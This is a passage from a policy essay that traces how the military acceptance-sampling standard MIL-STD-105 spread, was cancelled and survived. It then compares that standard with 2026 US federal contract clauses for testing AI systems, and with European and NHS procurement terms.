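Dodge also helped to bring sampling into civilian standards. During the war he chaired the American Standards Association's War Committee Z1, which wrote three quality control standards, Z1.1 to Z1.3. According to a colleague, he did much of the writing. After the war he chaired ASQ's standards committee for many years. When ANSI adopted edition D in 1971, it numbered the civilian version Z1.4, the next in the series. ISO followed in 1974 with its own version, ISO 2859.

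The civilian bodies changed the standard very little. ANSI's catalogue describes the tables and procedures in the 1993 edition of Z1.4 as "completely compatible" with MIL-STD-105. In *Military Standard 105*, Cook (2022) compares the military text with Z1.4 and finds a table that is identical, including its title, except for better typesetting. Cook also points out that the Pentagon cancelled its own standard in 1995 and turned to civilian standards descended from it.

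Because civilian tables closely copied MIL-STD-105, a supplier with both military and civilian customers could train its inspectors once and keep one kind of record. A different civilian table, even a better one, would have required the supplier to run two systems.

Other researchers built on the tables. In *Factors and Procedures for Applying the MIL-STD-105D Plans in Life and Reliability*, Goode, a professor at Cornell University, adapted them to tests of how long a product lasts. Goode did the work under a Navy research contract, and the Department of Defense reissued it for staff in government and industry. A buyer who switched to different tables would have lost the use of such extensions.

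### Why the cost-minimising plans did not win

MIL-STD-105 had rivals that took more account of cost. Dodge and Romig designed their 1941 tables to minimise total inspection. From 1960 the Danish statistician Anders Hald extended the idea to plans that minimise cost for any given estimate of how often lots of each quality will arrive (a prior distribution). Brown and Rutemiller observed, without explaining why, that neither approach had "achieved widespread popularity", whereas MIL-STD-105D, which ignores costs, had become dominant.

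An example from Dertien suggests part of the answer. A buyer receives lots of 2,500 units from a supplier whose goods are normally 1% defective, and wants no more than about a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 2% defective. The table below compares the Dodge–Romig plan that Dertien gives with the MIL-STD-105D plan for the same lot size, at inspection level II and an AQL of 1.0%. The chances of acceptance are calculated from standard probability formulas, adjusted for lot size in the Dodge–Romig plan.

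| | Dodge–Romig | MIL-STD-105D |
|---|---|---|
| Units inspected | 440 | 125 |
| Acceptance number | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of accepting a lot 1% defective | 73% | 96% |
| Chance of accepting a lot 2% defective | about 10% | 76% |

The Dodge–Romig plan protects the buyer far better against a single bad lot. It also fails about 27% of lots that are no worse than the supplier's average, and inspectors must then check the other 2,060 units in each. Across all lots, they inspect an average of about 1,000 units per lot. The military plan requires much less inspection and seldom rejects a lot at the AQL, but it relies on the switching rules to catch a supplier whose goods have gotten worse.

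The Dodge–Romig arrangement made sense inside the Bell System. Western Electric made the equipment that the telephone companies used, so the same group paid for the extra inspection and benefited from the better goods. The military bought from outside firms and could return rejected lots to them. Inspecting every shell in a lot was also impossible.

The rival plans also required information that buyer and supplier could dispute. A Western Electric handbook explains that the Dodge–Romig tables minimise inspection if the engineer selects a plan under the correct "process average", the supplier's normal defect rate. A buyer may not know that rate for a new supplier, and the supplier has an interest in understating it. Hald's plans required the user to estimate costs as well as the whole range of lot qualities. MIL-STD-105 required no such estimates, which probably made it easier to write into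 a contract, although neither Brown and Rutemiller nor Dertien offered this explanation.

The comparison is also imperfect. Dertien listed the Dodge–Romig tables among the most popular in 1958, so they had not failed from the start. They may have remained useful for inspection inside a factory, where one firm bears all the costs, while the military tables took over in contracts between firms. Hald's plans arrived when the Department of Defense already had its own tables, so their limited use is weak evidence of how they would have done in open competition.

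### What explains the spread

The military's buying power is the best-supported explanation for the first stage. Bell engineers published a sound method in 1929 and promoted it for years, but American industry largely ignored it until the armed services became a major customer and began to use sampling themselves. Britain is a partial counterexample, because manufacturers there had adopted statistical methods by 1937 without pressure from a wartime buyer. Buying power also cannot directly explain why firms without military contracts later chose the same tables.

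Ease of use clearly mattered. Dertien thought many plants hesitated to adopt statistical quality control because their managers did not understand it, and he blamed books full of formulas and unfamiliar terms. Tables removed most of that difficulty. Cook, as a statistician, finds it a little odd to give sampling procedures with so little context, but thinks a large organisation, and certainly an army, needs standard procedures. The Dodge–Romig plans also came in tables, however, so ease of use explains the preference for tables over custom-made plans better than the preference for the military tables over others.

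The training courses taught thousands of people to use sampling tables, but the courses' lasting effect is uncertain. When American manufacturers returned to consumer goods after the war, many stopped using statistical quality control. Demand was so high that they could sell everything they made, and many of the women who had worked in inspection left or lost their jobs to returning veterans who didn't have the training. The military kept requiring sampling in its contracts, which suggests that manufacturers kept using the training where a customer required it. The courses may have mattered more in the long run through the local groups that became ASQ, which later published the civilian standard.

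Price may also have helped. Works of the US government have no copyright in the United States, so anyone there could reprint the tables in a textbook or company manual without paying. Cook notes that the military text is free while the nearly identical Z1.4 costs $199. No study seems to have measured how much this mattered. Firms kept using Z1.4 after they had to pay for it, so the free text probably mattered more for attracting users than for keeping them.

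The last explanation is that suppliers learned the method on military contracts and then used it in their civilian work. A firm that had already trained its inspectors would have saved money by using the same tables for other customers and for its own suppliers. The Department of Defense made this easier by writing the 1963 edition broadly enough to cover raw materials, goods still in production, maintenance work and office records. But civilian practice also influenced the military. Dertien reports that large commercial buyers, like government ones, stated the allowable percentage of defectives in their purchase orders, and that the military tried to use established commercial figures where it could. Electron tube manufacturers, for example, had agreed on one figure for civilian and military customers. The evidence that suppliers carried the standard into civilian trade is therefore circumstantial.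 The dates and the close copying of the tables fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if civilian buyers had copied a free and familiar document themselves.

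## Why did the Pentagon cancel the standard, and what replaced it?

The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-105 in February 1995. By then, its quality managers had spent more than eight years trying to remove the acceptable quality level (AQL) from military documents, because they thought it encouraged suppliers to treat some defects as normal. The Secretary of Defense had also ordered the services to stop relying on military standards of every kind. The department suggested a civilian copy of the standard's tables as a replacement, so buyers and suppliers could carry on much as before.

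### How the department turned against its own tables

In the foreword to the 1989 edition, the Department of Defense wrote that military specifications, which describe products and the tests they have to pass, "should not contain requirements for use of specific sampling plans" and should not require AQLs. The department still published the tables but advised its own staff not to require them.

Richter and Lorber (1994), in *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, trace the Pentagon's campaign against acceptable quality levels (AQLs) to an October 1986 memorandum that ordered staff to remove them from specifications. In 1987 the department told staff to keep sampling but to accept a lot only if the sample contained no defective items. In February 1989, three months before it issued the last edition of MIL-STD-105, it banned publication of any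 specification containing an AQL. Lorber was not a neutral source, since he had written one of the policies for eliminating AQLs as an Army quality official.

The orders were hard to carry out. The department set a deadline of 30 June 1989 and then postponed it. In October 1990 one official called for a handbook explaining what staff should do instead. Ten days later another rejected the idea as impractical while the department was cutting its documents. In April 1991 General McCausland of the Defense Logistics Agency proposed lowering the acceptance numbers in stages, with every 2 becoming a 1. In the lamp example, this change would have turned the normal plan into the tightened one. According to Richter and Lorber, the lack of guidance led contractors and government staff to inspect every unit, which was expensive.

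### The criticism of the AQL

The most common complaint was that an AQL seemed to give suppliers permission to ship defects. Until the mid-1950s, AQLs appeared in procedures for government inspectors, which were not part of the contract. The department then moved them into product specifications and left most inspection to suppliers, so a supplier could read the AQL as a contract term. Richter and Lorber write that plans allowing, say, three defects led industry to believe the military would accept less than it had asked for. The plans also gave Congress and the public the impression that the military would willingly pay for defective goods.

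Liuzza and Pap, quality specialists at Picatinny Arsenal, made the same argument in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*. The contract demanded goods without defects, but the sampling plan let a supplier offer a sample containing defectives as proof that the lot complied. They asked how many employees would put up with one error in every 100 pay stubs. In their account, buyers and suppliers relaxed whenever lots passed, but explained failures as statistical flukes and arranged waivers.

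The standard's text ruled out this reading of the AQL, and suppliers who did better earned reduced inspection. Liuzza and Pap concede that proper use of MIL-STD-105 did not prevent improvement, but blame the habits that had grown up around it. They give no figures showing that suppliers working to an AQL improved more slowly than others. Still, a supplier exactly at the AQL already had about 96% of its lots accepted, so it had little reason to spend money on improving.

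Critics also said that inspection comes too late. By the time an inspector finds a bad lot, the supplier has already paid to make it, and someone has to sort, repair or scrap it. Under statistical process control, workers measure units during production and look for a cause when the measurements drift further than ordinary variation would explain. American manufacturers turned to this approach in the mid-1980s, when they were losing sales to Japanese firms that had higher quality and less waste.

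The plans were also unsuitable for quality measured in defective parts per million, as the department admitted in the 1989 text. The lowest AQL in the tables was 0.010%, or 100 parts per million. Under the normal single plan for that AQL, a buyer accepts a lot if a sample of 1,250 units contains no defectives. A buyer who uses that plan still accepts 54% of lots with five times that defect rate. To have only a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 100 defectives per million, an inspector would have to test about 23,000 units and accept the lot only if none were defective.

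Such low rates matter in electronics because one device contains so many parts. If a device has 1,000 parts and 0.1% of parts are defective, only 37% of devices have no defective parts. At 100 defective parts per million, the share rises to 90%. Liuzza and Pap write that a minor fault in a $5 part could cause a $5 million system to fail.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose ideas shaped the quality movement of the 1980s, went further. In his book *Out of the Crisis*, he argued that a buyer should usually inspect either all incoming goods or none, rather than a sample. Let $p$ be the supplier's average defect rate, $k_1$ the cost of inspecting one unit, and $k_2$ the cost of the damage when a defective unit gets into production. Leaving a unit uninspected costs $p\,k_2$ on average, and inspecting it costs $k_1$. So the buyer should inspect nothing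 if $p < k_1/k_2$ and everything if $p > k_1/k_2$.

Suppose it costs 10 cents to test a lamp and $20 to deal with a bad one after installation. The break-even defect rate is 0.5%. If 0.2% of a supplier's lamps are defective, skipping the test costs an average of 4 cents a lamp, so the buyer should not test. If 1% are defective, skipping it costs 20 cents a lamp, so the buyer should test them all.

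The argument against sampling depends on a stable process, in which every unit has the same independent chance of being defective. In that case, an inspector learns nothing about the rest of the lot from a sample. If three of the 80 lamps sampled from a lot of 1,000 are bad, and the lot came from a stable 1% process, the other 920 are still 1% defective on average. Rejecting the lot gains the buyer nothing, because the next lot will be no better.

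Real suppliers are often less steady than this, and a buyer may not know a new supplier's defect rate at all. Suppose each lot has 1,000 lamps, and nine lots in ten are 0.2% defective while the tenth is 3% defective. The average is 0.48%, just below the break-even rate. Testing nothing costs about $96 per lot, and testing everything costs $100. If the buyer tests 80 lamps from each lot and tests the rest only when one of them is defective, the average cost falls to about $62. Sampling is worthwhile here because it helps the buyer tell good lots from bad ones. Deming's rule also doesn't help a buyer of shells, who can't test them all because testing a shell means firing it.

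### The Perry memorandum

The department's quality managers wanted to be rid of MIL-STD-105 because of criticism of the AQL, but the order that led to its cancellation came out of a much broader reform. McNally (1998) reports in *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* that there were about 30,000 military specifications and standards by the early 1990s. Defence budgets were falling, and commercial electronics firms took three or four years to design a product while the military took eight to ten. Many of these firms had little interest in defence work that required separate records and methods. McNally cites an industry estimate that unique government requirements raised overhead to two or three times that of commercial work.

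In *Specifications & Standards*, a memorandum dated 29 June 1994, Secretary of Defense William Perry set a new order of preference for buying new systems. Buyers were to use a performance specification, which states what a product has to do and leaves the design to the supplier. If that was impractical, they were to use a non-government standard. They could use a military standard only as a last resort, and only if a senior official approved a waiver.

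Perry also told the services to replace testing and inspection with process controls where they could. Under his memorandum, a standard cited directly in a contract's product specification was still binding, but anything cited further down the chain became guidance. Perry exempted repeat purchases of items already in the inventory from the waiver rule, so older specifications could keep citing military standards.

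The department had already been trying to reduce its reliance on military specifications for more than 20 years, with "only modest success", according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. This time the services acted quickly. McNally, an Air Force officer who worked on contracting policy, thought they were too zealous and complained that they were banning military specifications without checking whether a commercial one existed. That objection hardly applied to MIL-STD-105, which had an almost identical civilian counterpart.

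The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, also directed them in Circular A-119 to prefer voluntary consensus standards to government ones where practical. Fortini (2026), a member of the statistics committee at the standards body ASTM, connects the cancellation to this circular, which the office reissued in 1993 and revised in 1998. Congress put the preference into law in March 1996, a year too late to have caused the cancellation. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act requires agencies to use such standards unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

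### Three cancellation notices

The department cancelled the same edition three times, and each time it gave buyers different advice.

| Date of notice | What the department told buyers to use |
|---|---|
| February 1995 | An acceptable non-government standard, such as ANSI/ASQC Z1.4-1993 |
| March 2001 | No direct replacement, but buyers should consider MIL-STD-1916 |
| February 2008 | Either MIL-STD-1916 or ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 |

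The 1995 notice, reproduced in EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995), withdrew the department's copy of the tables and referred buyers to the civilian version, Z1.4. This seems inconsistent with the campaign against AQLs, because the plans in Z1.4 are also indexed by AQL. Richter and Lorber had recommended the switch. They wanted to keep the civilian tables for simple, fully specified products with a good record and introduce a new standard for the rest, which was not ready until April 1996.

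Nimonik's *Whatever happened to MIL-STD-105?*, a blog post from a firm that deals in standards, suggests that the 2008 notice responded to complaints about the 2001 notice. The guess is reasonable, since the department restored the option it had dropped.

### What MIL-STD-1916 requires

MIL-STD-1916 is the department's own successor to the old tables. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1916* (1996) gives the purpose as moving suppliers from detecting defects to preventing them. The buyer chooses one of seven verification levels, with larger samples for more important features of the product. The lot size determines one of five code letters, and the level and letter together determine the sample size. The standard has no AQLs and no acceptance numbers to look up. In Integrated Publishing's copy of *MIL-STD-1916*, a lot is acceptable only if the inspector finds no defective units in the sample. The standard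 kept normal, tightened and reduced inspection.

One plan in MIL-STD-1916 has a sample of 80 units, the same as the letter-J plan in the old tables. The table below compares the chance that a lot passes each plan, calculated with the formula for the operating characteristic curve.

| True defect rate | MIL-STD-105, letter J (80 units, two defectives allowed) | MIL-STD-1916 (80 units, none allowed) |
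|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 0.1% | Almost 100% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 67% |
| 1% | 95% | 45% |
| 2% | 78% | 20% |
| 5% | 23% | 2% |

A supplier whose goods are 1% defective goes from passing nearly every lot to failing more than half of them. But the new plan is no better at confirming very low defect rates, since a lot that is 0.1% defective still passes 92% of the time. Liuzza and Pap accept that zero-defect plans "don't change the statistics", but argue that they put pressure on the supplier because every defective in a sample requires a response.

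Critics objected that such plans would lead buyers to reject too many good lots. Liuzza and Pap replied that when a sample contains a defective item, the buyer withholds acceptance rather than automatically rejecting the lot. The supplier has to take corrective steps, and the two then negotiate over whether to sort, rework or use the lot as it is. This procedure still allows the same waivers they had criticised under the old system. They also noted that the zero-defect requirement does not apply to destructive tests, so it did not cover the ammunition buyers for whom the Army first adopted sampling.

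The department regarded the sampling plans as a fallback. A supplier could instead propose its own process controls as the basis for acceptance and, if the government approved them, avoid the prescribed sampling. An early version of the draft, which Richter and Lorber describe, shows how this might work. It used a capability index, a measure of how comfortably a process stays within its limits:

$$C_{pk} = \frac{\text{distance from the average measurement to the nearest limit}}{3 \times \text{standard deviation}}$$

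For critical features, a supplier with an index of 1.33 would still have to check every unit. At 1.66 it could use zero-defect sampling, and at 2.00 it could stop sampling. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, these values correspond to about 30, 0.3 and 0.001 units per million beyond the nearest limit. Measurements can therefore support claims about defect rates far too low to check by counting defective units. These claims depend on the process staying stable and on the normal curve holding far from the average, where there is almost no data to test it.

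Many suppliers were not ready for this route. Richter and Lorber cite a review of plants where the government oversaw quality. About 800 facilities met the military's full quality-programme specification, 7,200 met a simpler inspection specification, and nearly 8,000 worked only to the basic inspection clause in their contracts. For most of them, sampling was the realistic option for some time.

### Why the old tables survived

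The cancellation notices applied to future military purchases. They did not change contracts between private firms, which could keep using the tables without the Pentagon's permission. Many companies had written their own versions of the published plans into their procedures. Fortini confirms that industry also kept using the originals, especially MIL-STD-105E, after the cancellation.

People still used the standard after it was cancelled. In a forum thread titled *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size*, Yeung (2004), a merchandise inspector in Hong Kong, was trying to work out whether it required a sample of 500 or 800. A Canadian engineering exam published by EGBC (2013) asks candidates to use MIL-STD-105E to find a sampling plan for lots of 1,500 at an AQL of 1%. The answer is 125 units with three defectives allowed. Candidates must also calculate the buyer's risk at a 3% defect rate, which is 48%.

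Private standards bodies kept the tables in print. Besides the versions from ANSI and ISO, ASTM (2005) published one based directly on MIL-STD-105E. According to Fortini, the ASTM committee did this because it feared that the military text would disappear and expected other bodies to alter their versions over time. ASTM therefore froze the main body of the text and left only the surrounding sections open to revision. It later did the same with MIL-STD-1916, although the department still uses that standard.

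The fear of gradual change was justified. The ANSI and ISO versions still use the basic tables of 1963, but Fortini reports changes to the terminology and to details of the switching rules. The criticism that helped to end the military standard also led to a new name for the AQL, "acceptance quality limit", which sounds less like approval of defects.

After the cancellation, the current text was copyrighted and had to be bought. For this reason, Cook reprinted the military version of a table that appears in both. A small supplier whose customer cites Z1.4 has to buy it or rely on an old copy of the military text, which gives the same basic sampling plan but may differ on when to switch between plans. Fortini advises firms making new agreements to cite one of the successors. Citing the cancelled edition does have practical advantages, since both sides can read it for free and nobody will revise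 it.

A default can outlive its sponsor and the reasons for adopting it. The Pentagon began removing AQLs in 1986 and withdrew the standard in 1995, yet in 2008 it was again offering its own buyers the civilian version. To stop using the tables, thousands of firms would have had to rewrite their contracts and retrain their inspectors, and most had no strong reason to do so. Continued use of the tables did limited harm because the arithmetic is still valid, and a random sample of 80 lamps is as informative now as it was in 1963. AI benchmarks lose their value much faster, so an evaluation plan that stayed in contracts after its sponsor had abandoned it could leave buyers relying on a test that gave them little useful information.

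## What do public contracts require of AI evaluation now?

The main AI clause in US federal contracts gives the government a right to test the systems it buys but doesn't specify a test. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, issued the clause in autumn 2026. An agency using GSA's clause can decide what to test and what counts as a failure after it signs the contract, whereas a contract that cited MIL-STD-105D set the size of the test and the pass mark in advance.

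### How GSA's clause became binding

GSA produced a first draft of the clause in January 2026, an informal second draft in March and a formal request for comments on 17 June, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation before going through formal rulemaking. The deviation took effect on 19 October and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

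A deviation binds the agency's own buyers first. In April, GSA (2026) told its purchasing staff to follow the text of its deviations instead of the published regulation. The Department of Defense's 1963 order to use MIL-STD-105D worked the same way.

GSA intended its AI clause for its government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. These include the Federal Supply Schedule, through which agencies buy commercial products at terms GSA has already negotiated. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

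The clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and the product handles government data. It doesn't cover tools that a contractor uses only inside its own business. The clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, so a vendor can't use those terms to forbid the government's tests.

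### What the government may test

The clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the government may run its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. Testing the configured system is sensible because instructions, filters and connected documents can change how a model answers, so a score for the bare model may not apply to the product an agency uses.

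GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), doesn't specify a test, number of tasks, grading method or pass mark. Will's, Wiley's and Zava's accounts of the final text don't mention any either.

In the March draft, GSA also classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government data and reserved the right to keep them secret. The draft barred contractors from training models on government data, so a developer that found test questions in its logs would have breached the contract by training on them. These terms would have protected held-out items fairly well on paper, although an agency might struggle to prove a breach. But secrecy also prevents the supplier from running the test before delivery, which a lamp maker could do with the published tables of MIL-STD-105.

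| | MIL-STD-105D, cited in a contract | GSA's AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| What to test for | Defects under the buyer's product specification | Bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses |
| Size of the test | Sample size from the tables | Government's choice |
| Pass mark | Acceptance number from the tables | None |
| Can the supplier run the same test first? | Yes | Only if the government shares it |
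| Consequence of poor results | Rejected lots, then tightened inspection, then a stop | Possible suspension, at the government's discretion |

GSA's final clause gives the government a broader power to suspend use of a model than the June draft did. The draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the final clause allows it "at any time". An agency can therefore stop using a system that did well on every test, or keep using one that did badly. MIL-STD-105 gave suppliers more certainty because its rules fixed when sampling stopped and when it could resume.

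This discretion worries civil liberties groups as well as vendors. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and wants requirements that contractors and the educated public can understand. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause a clear improvement on the drafts but thinks it still leaves an official some room to coerce a vendor.

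A published evaluation plan would partly answer this objection. The agency would have to state which answers count as failures before it saw the results, and a vendor could challenge a suspension that didn't follow from those results. The agency could publish the grading rules and the pass mark while keeping the test items secret.

### When the supplier changes the model

Unlike a lamp maker, the developer of a model that agencies use over the internet can change the product after the buyer has accepted it. The clause therefore requires the contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful.

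Zava points out that this is not advance warning, since the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem. The duty also depends on the contractor looking for problems. A contractor that never tests for bias after an update may have nothing to report, so the duty burdens careful contractors more than careless ones. MIL-STD-105 avoided this problem because its switching rules tightened inspection when lots were rejected, whether or not the supplier had noticed a decline.

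Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must also use reasonable efforts to give the government access to its replacement while the old one still works, with an overlap of at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This is the part of the clause most like acceptance sampling, because the buyer gets a chance to inspect each new version before relying on it, as with a new lot.

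The right is weaker when the contractor doesn't control the model. If another company decides to retire it, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. The agency may get less than 30 days of overlap, or none.

Zava gives a current example of how short these periods are. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. The date in the version's name is 29 September 2025, so a buyer that adopted it immediately would have had about 14 months of use. OpenAI planned to shut down Evals, its dashboard and programming interface for testing models, also on 30 November. A buyer that relied on Evals would have had to rebuild its tests while comparing the old and new models.

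The 30 days are useful mainly to an agency that already has its own test, as Zava argues. That agency can run the same tasks on both models and compare their failures, cost and speed. An agency that starts writing tasks when the notice arrives may not finish before the old model becomes unavailable.

### Suppliers who did not build the model

The manufacturer of a rejected lot of shells could usually find and correct the fault because it ran the factory. Many companies that sell AI to the government have no such control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most of them build on or use somebody else's model and lack the technical access or bargaining power to make the developer comply.

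The June draft required contractors to certify within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition replied that commercial developers typically don't share this information with customers. It asked GSA to excuse contractors when a developer refused to cooperate, and to require only commercially reasonable efforts to obtain information from developers.

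GSA moved some way towards this position. Under the final clause, the contractor must use best efforts when vetting AI subcontractors, and the clause extends only to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor is still responsible overall for carrying out the clause. GSA also capped what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order's value.

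The same difficulty would arise if a contract named an evaluation plan. A reseller could run the tests and report the score, but it couldn't retrain a model that failed. It could add filters, change the instructions or offer a different model. The plan would put pressure on the developer only if enough resellers threatened to switch to another developer.

### White House policy and the general purchasing rules

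GSA's clause falls under policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI before deployment and complete an impact assessment when the AI's output could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but it lets them choose the tests. GSA cited both memoranda in its March 2026 draft, and the Coalition treated M-25-22 as current policy in its August comments.

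The Coalition argued that GSA had defined the clause's scope too loosely, quoting M-25-22 as requiring the government to communicate "clear and specific requirements" to vendors. That requirement supports naming a test at least as strongly, since a vendor can't tell from the phrase "other factors determined by the Government" what its product has to do.

A July 2025 executive order also limits what GSA can change. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". That December, OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, telling agencies how to apply the order. The March draft listed the principles, including truthfulness and political neutrality. GSA removed the list from the final clause, but contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington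 University, told Will that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually".

A single contract can involve both bias testing that the contractor runs and describes, and a separate assessment by the government. The published terms don't require the two to use the same tasks or definition of bias, so a contractor could pass its own test and fail the government's without either party having made a mistake.

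GSA's clause is part of that agency's own purchasing regulation. The FAR Council writes the general rules for federal purchasing, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and a clause there could apply to agencies that don't buy through GSA. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that industry groups and legal experts asked the Council in October 2026 to set standards for AI in procurement. The article highlights the lack of any acquisition rule on how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. Such a rule would govern the government's conduct as a buyer but would not set performance requirements for vendors' AI products.

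Agencies have some shared testing to draw on. In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a platform where federal staff can try and compare models from several developers. The NIST programme that tests models on held-out items publishes its scores. GSA's clause does not require a model to reach a pass mark on either. An agency could write a pass mark into its own order, but it would have to choose and defend the number itself.

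### Contracts outside the United States

In March 2025, the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI that European public buyers can use. In the version for high-risk systems, the parties describe the accuracy metrics and levels in an annex. A completed contract can therefore include a pass mark, such as 95% of documents correctly sorted.

This is closer to the 1963 arrangement, but the European buyer has no tables for turning the required score into a number of test tasks and has to work that out itself. If it writes "95% accurate" in the annex and tests only 20 documents, a system that is 90% accurate will pass 39% of the time by getting at least 19 right. The contract has to specify the size of the test as well as the required score, and the model clauses leave that to the parties.

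In April 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up medical consultations, NHS England told buyers to check that suppliers complied with DCB0129, an existing standard for managing clinical risk. The standard requires the supplier to identify how its product could harm patients, assess each hazard and record what it has done to reduce the risk.

A supplier can prepare for DCB0129 before it bids and use the same file for many hospitals, which is much of what made MIL-STD-105 convenient. But DCB0129 governs the supplier's process and doesn't set a maximum error rate. Two note-writing tools could both comply even if one invented details twice as often as the other, so a hospital that cared about the difference would still need a test.

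### How much leverage the government has

During the Second World War the armed services bought nearly all the artillery shells that American factories made, so a manufacturer that disliked the Army's sampling tables had no other large customer. AI developers sell to businesses and consumers all over the world, and the US government is a small customer by comparison.

Federal contracts appear to make up a small share of OpenAI's revenue. In June 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million over about a year. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. If the department had spent the full $200 million, it would have accounted for about 1% of revenue at that rate. If civilian agencies had spent another $600 million, the federal share would have been about 4%. These figures exclude agencies that use OpenAI's models through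 another company, such as Microsoft, but that spending would have to be enormous to make the government a dominant customer.

The share of revenue that comes from governments differs greatly between firms. Palantir, which sells data analysis software and builds other companies' models into it, got more than half of its 2024 revenue from governments. It asked GSA to withdraw the AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the other large firms that objected. But both could do without federal AI sales far more easily than Palantir could. A test written into federal contracts would put the most pressure on specialist government suppliers, most of which don't train the leading models.

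Discounted deals weaken the financial leverage further. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1 per agency through OneGov, the GSA programme that negotiates prices for the whole government. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a later deal with a Maryland firm for reduced prices on licences and pilots until 30 September 2028. The firm's name, (US)AI, is easily confused with that of GSA's own testing platform.

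A company that charges the government $1 probably hopes that federal staff will get used to its product and that agencies will pay more later. It may also value the government as a reference for other customers. Withholding payment would not put pressure on such a company, but ending the relationship might. The low price also reduces the contractor's exposure under GSA's new clause, because the 25% cap on decommissioning costs would be 25 cents for a $1 order.

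When a discount period ends and the vendor wants a full-price contract, an agency has a good opportunity to make a passing evaluation result a condition of renewal. Its position would be stronger if its staff could still switch easily to a competitor, but they may not be able to after two years of building one product into their work.

The government can also exclude a company. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the court read the supply-chain security law broadly, which may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

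Exclusion can cost a company more than the lost federal sales, because other contractors may drop its products to protect their own contracts. Even so, Anthropic fought the designation in court and asked for a rehearing after it lost. A different federal court had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The episode is therefore only limited evidence that the government could impose an evaluation plan by threatening to exclude developers. The dispute was also about the permitted uses of a model, and a developer might resist less if the government only wanted to have its model tested.

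### How federal terms could spread

Market share may understate the government's influence, since other buyers can copy its contracts. MIL-STD-105 spread to civilian firms that had no military customers, and a federal AI clause could spread the same way. Zava already recommends that private companies borrow the structure of GSA's clause when they renew contracts with AI vendors, particularly the overlap between old and new models and the right to run their own tests, but warns them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

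State and local governments have a more direct route, because federal law lets them buy information technology through GSA's schedules. The March draft defined "the Government" to include every body entitled to buy through GSA. States also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs a competition and negotiates a contract, and other states and local governments can adopt its terms without repeating the process.

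The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of the provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The large share of boilerplate supports the copying argument, because purchasing staff evidently reuse text when they have it. The small shares in the other two categories show that terms about how an AI system behaves had not yet become part of that text.

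Shared tests would also save smaller buyers money. In a separate set of more than 600 state contracts, the Federation found a median value of about $1 million. If a good set of test tasks for a benefits chatbot cost $100,000 to write and check, a state paying alone would add a tenth to the price of a median-priced contract, while 50 buyers sharing the tasks would pay $2,000 each. The $100,000 is only an illustration, but sharing would reduce each buyer's part of any fixed cost in the same way.

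GSA's clause is less useful to copy than MIL-STD-105 was, because it lacks a ready-made test plan. A county that copies it gains the right to run its own benchmarks but still has to find the benchmarks, the staff and a pass mark. The Federation reports that many agencies are poorly equipped to evaluate the AI they buy, so many would probably never use the right.

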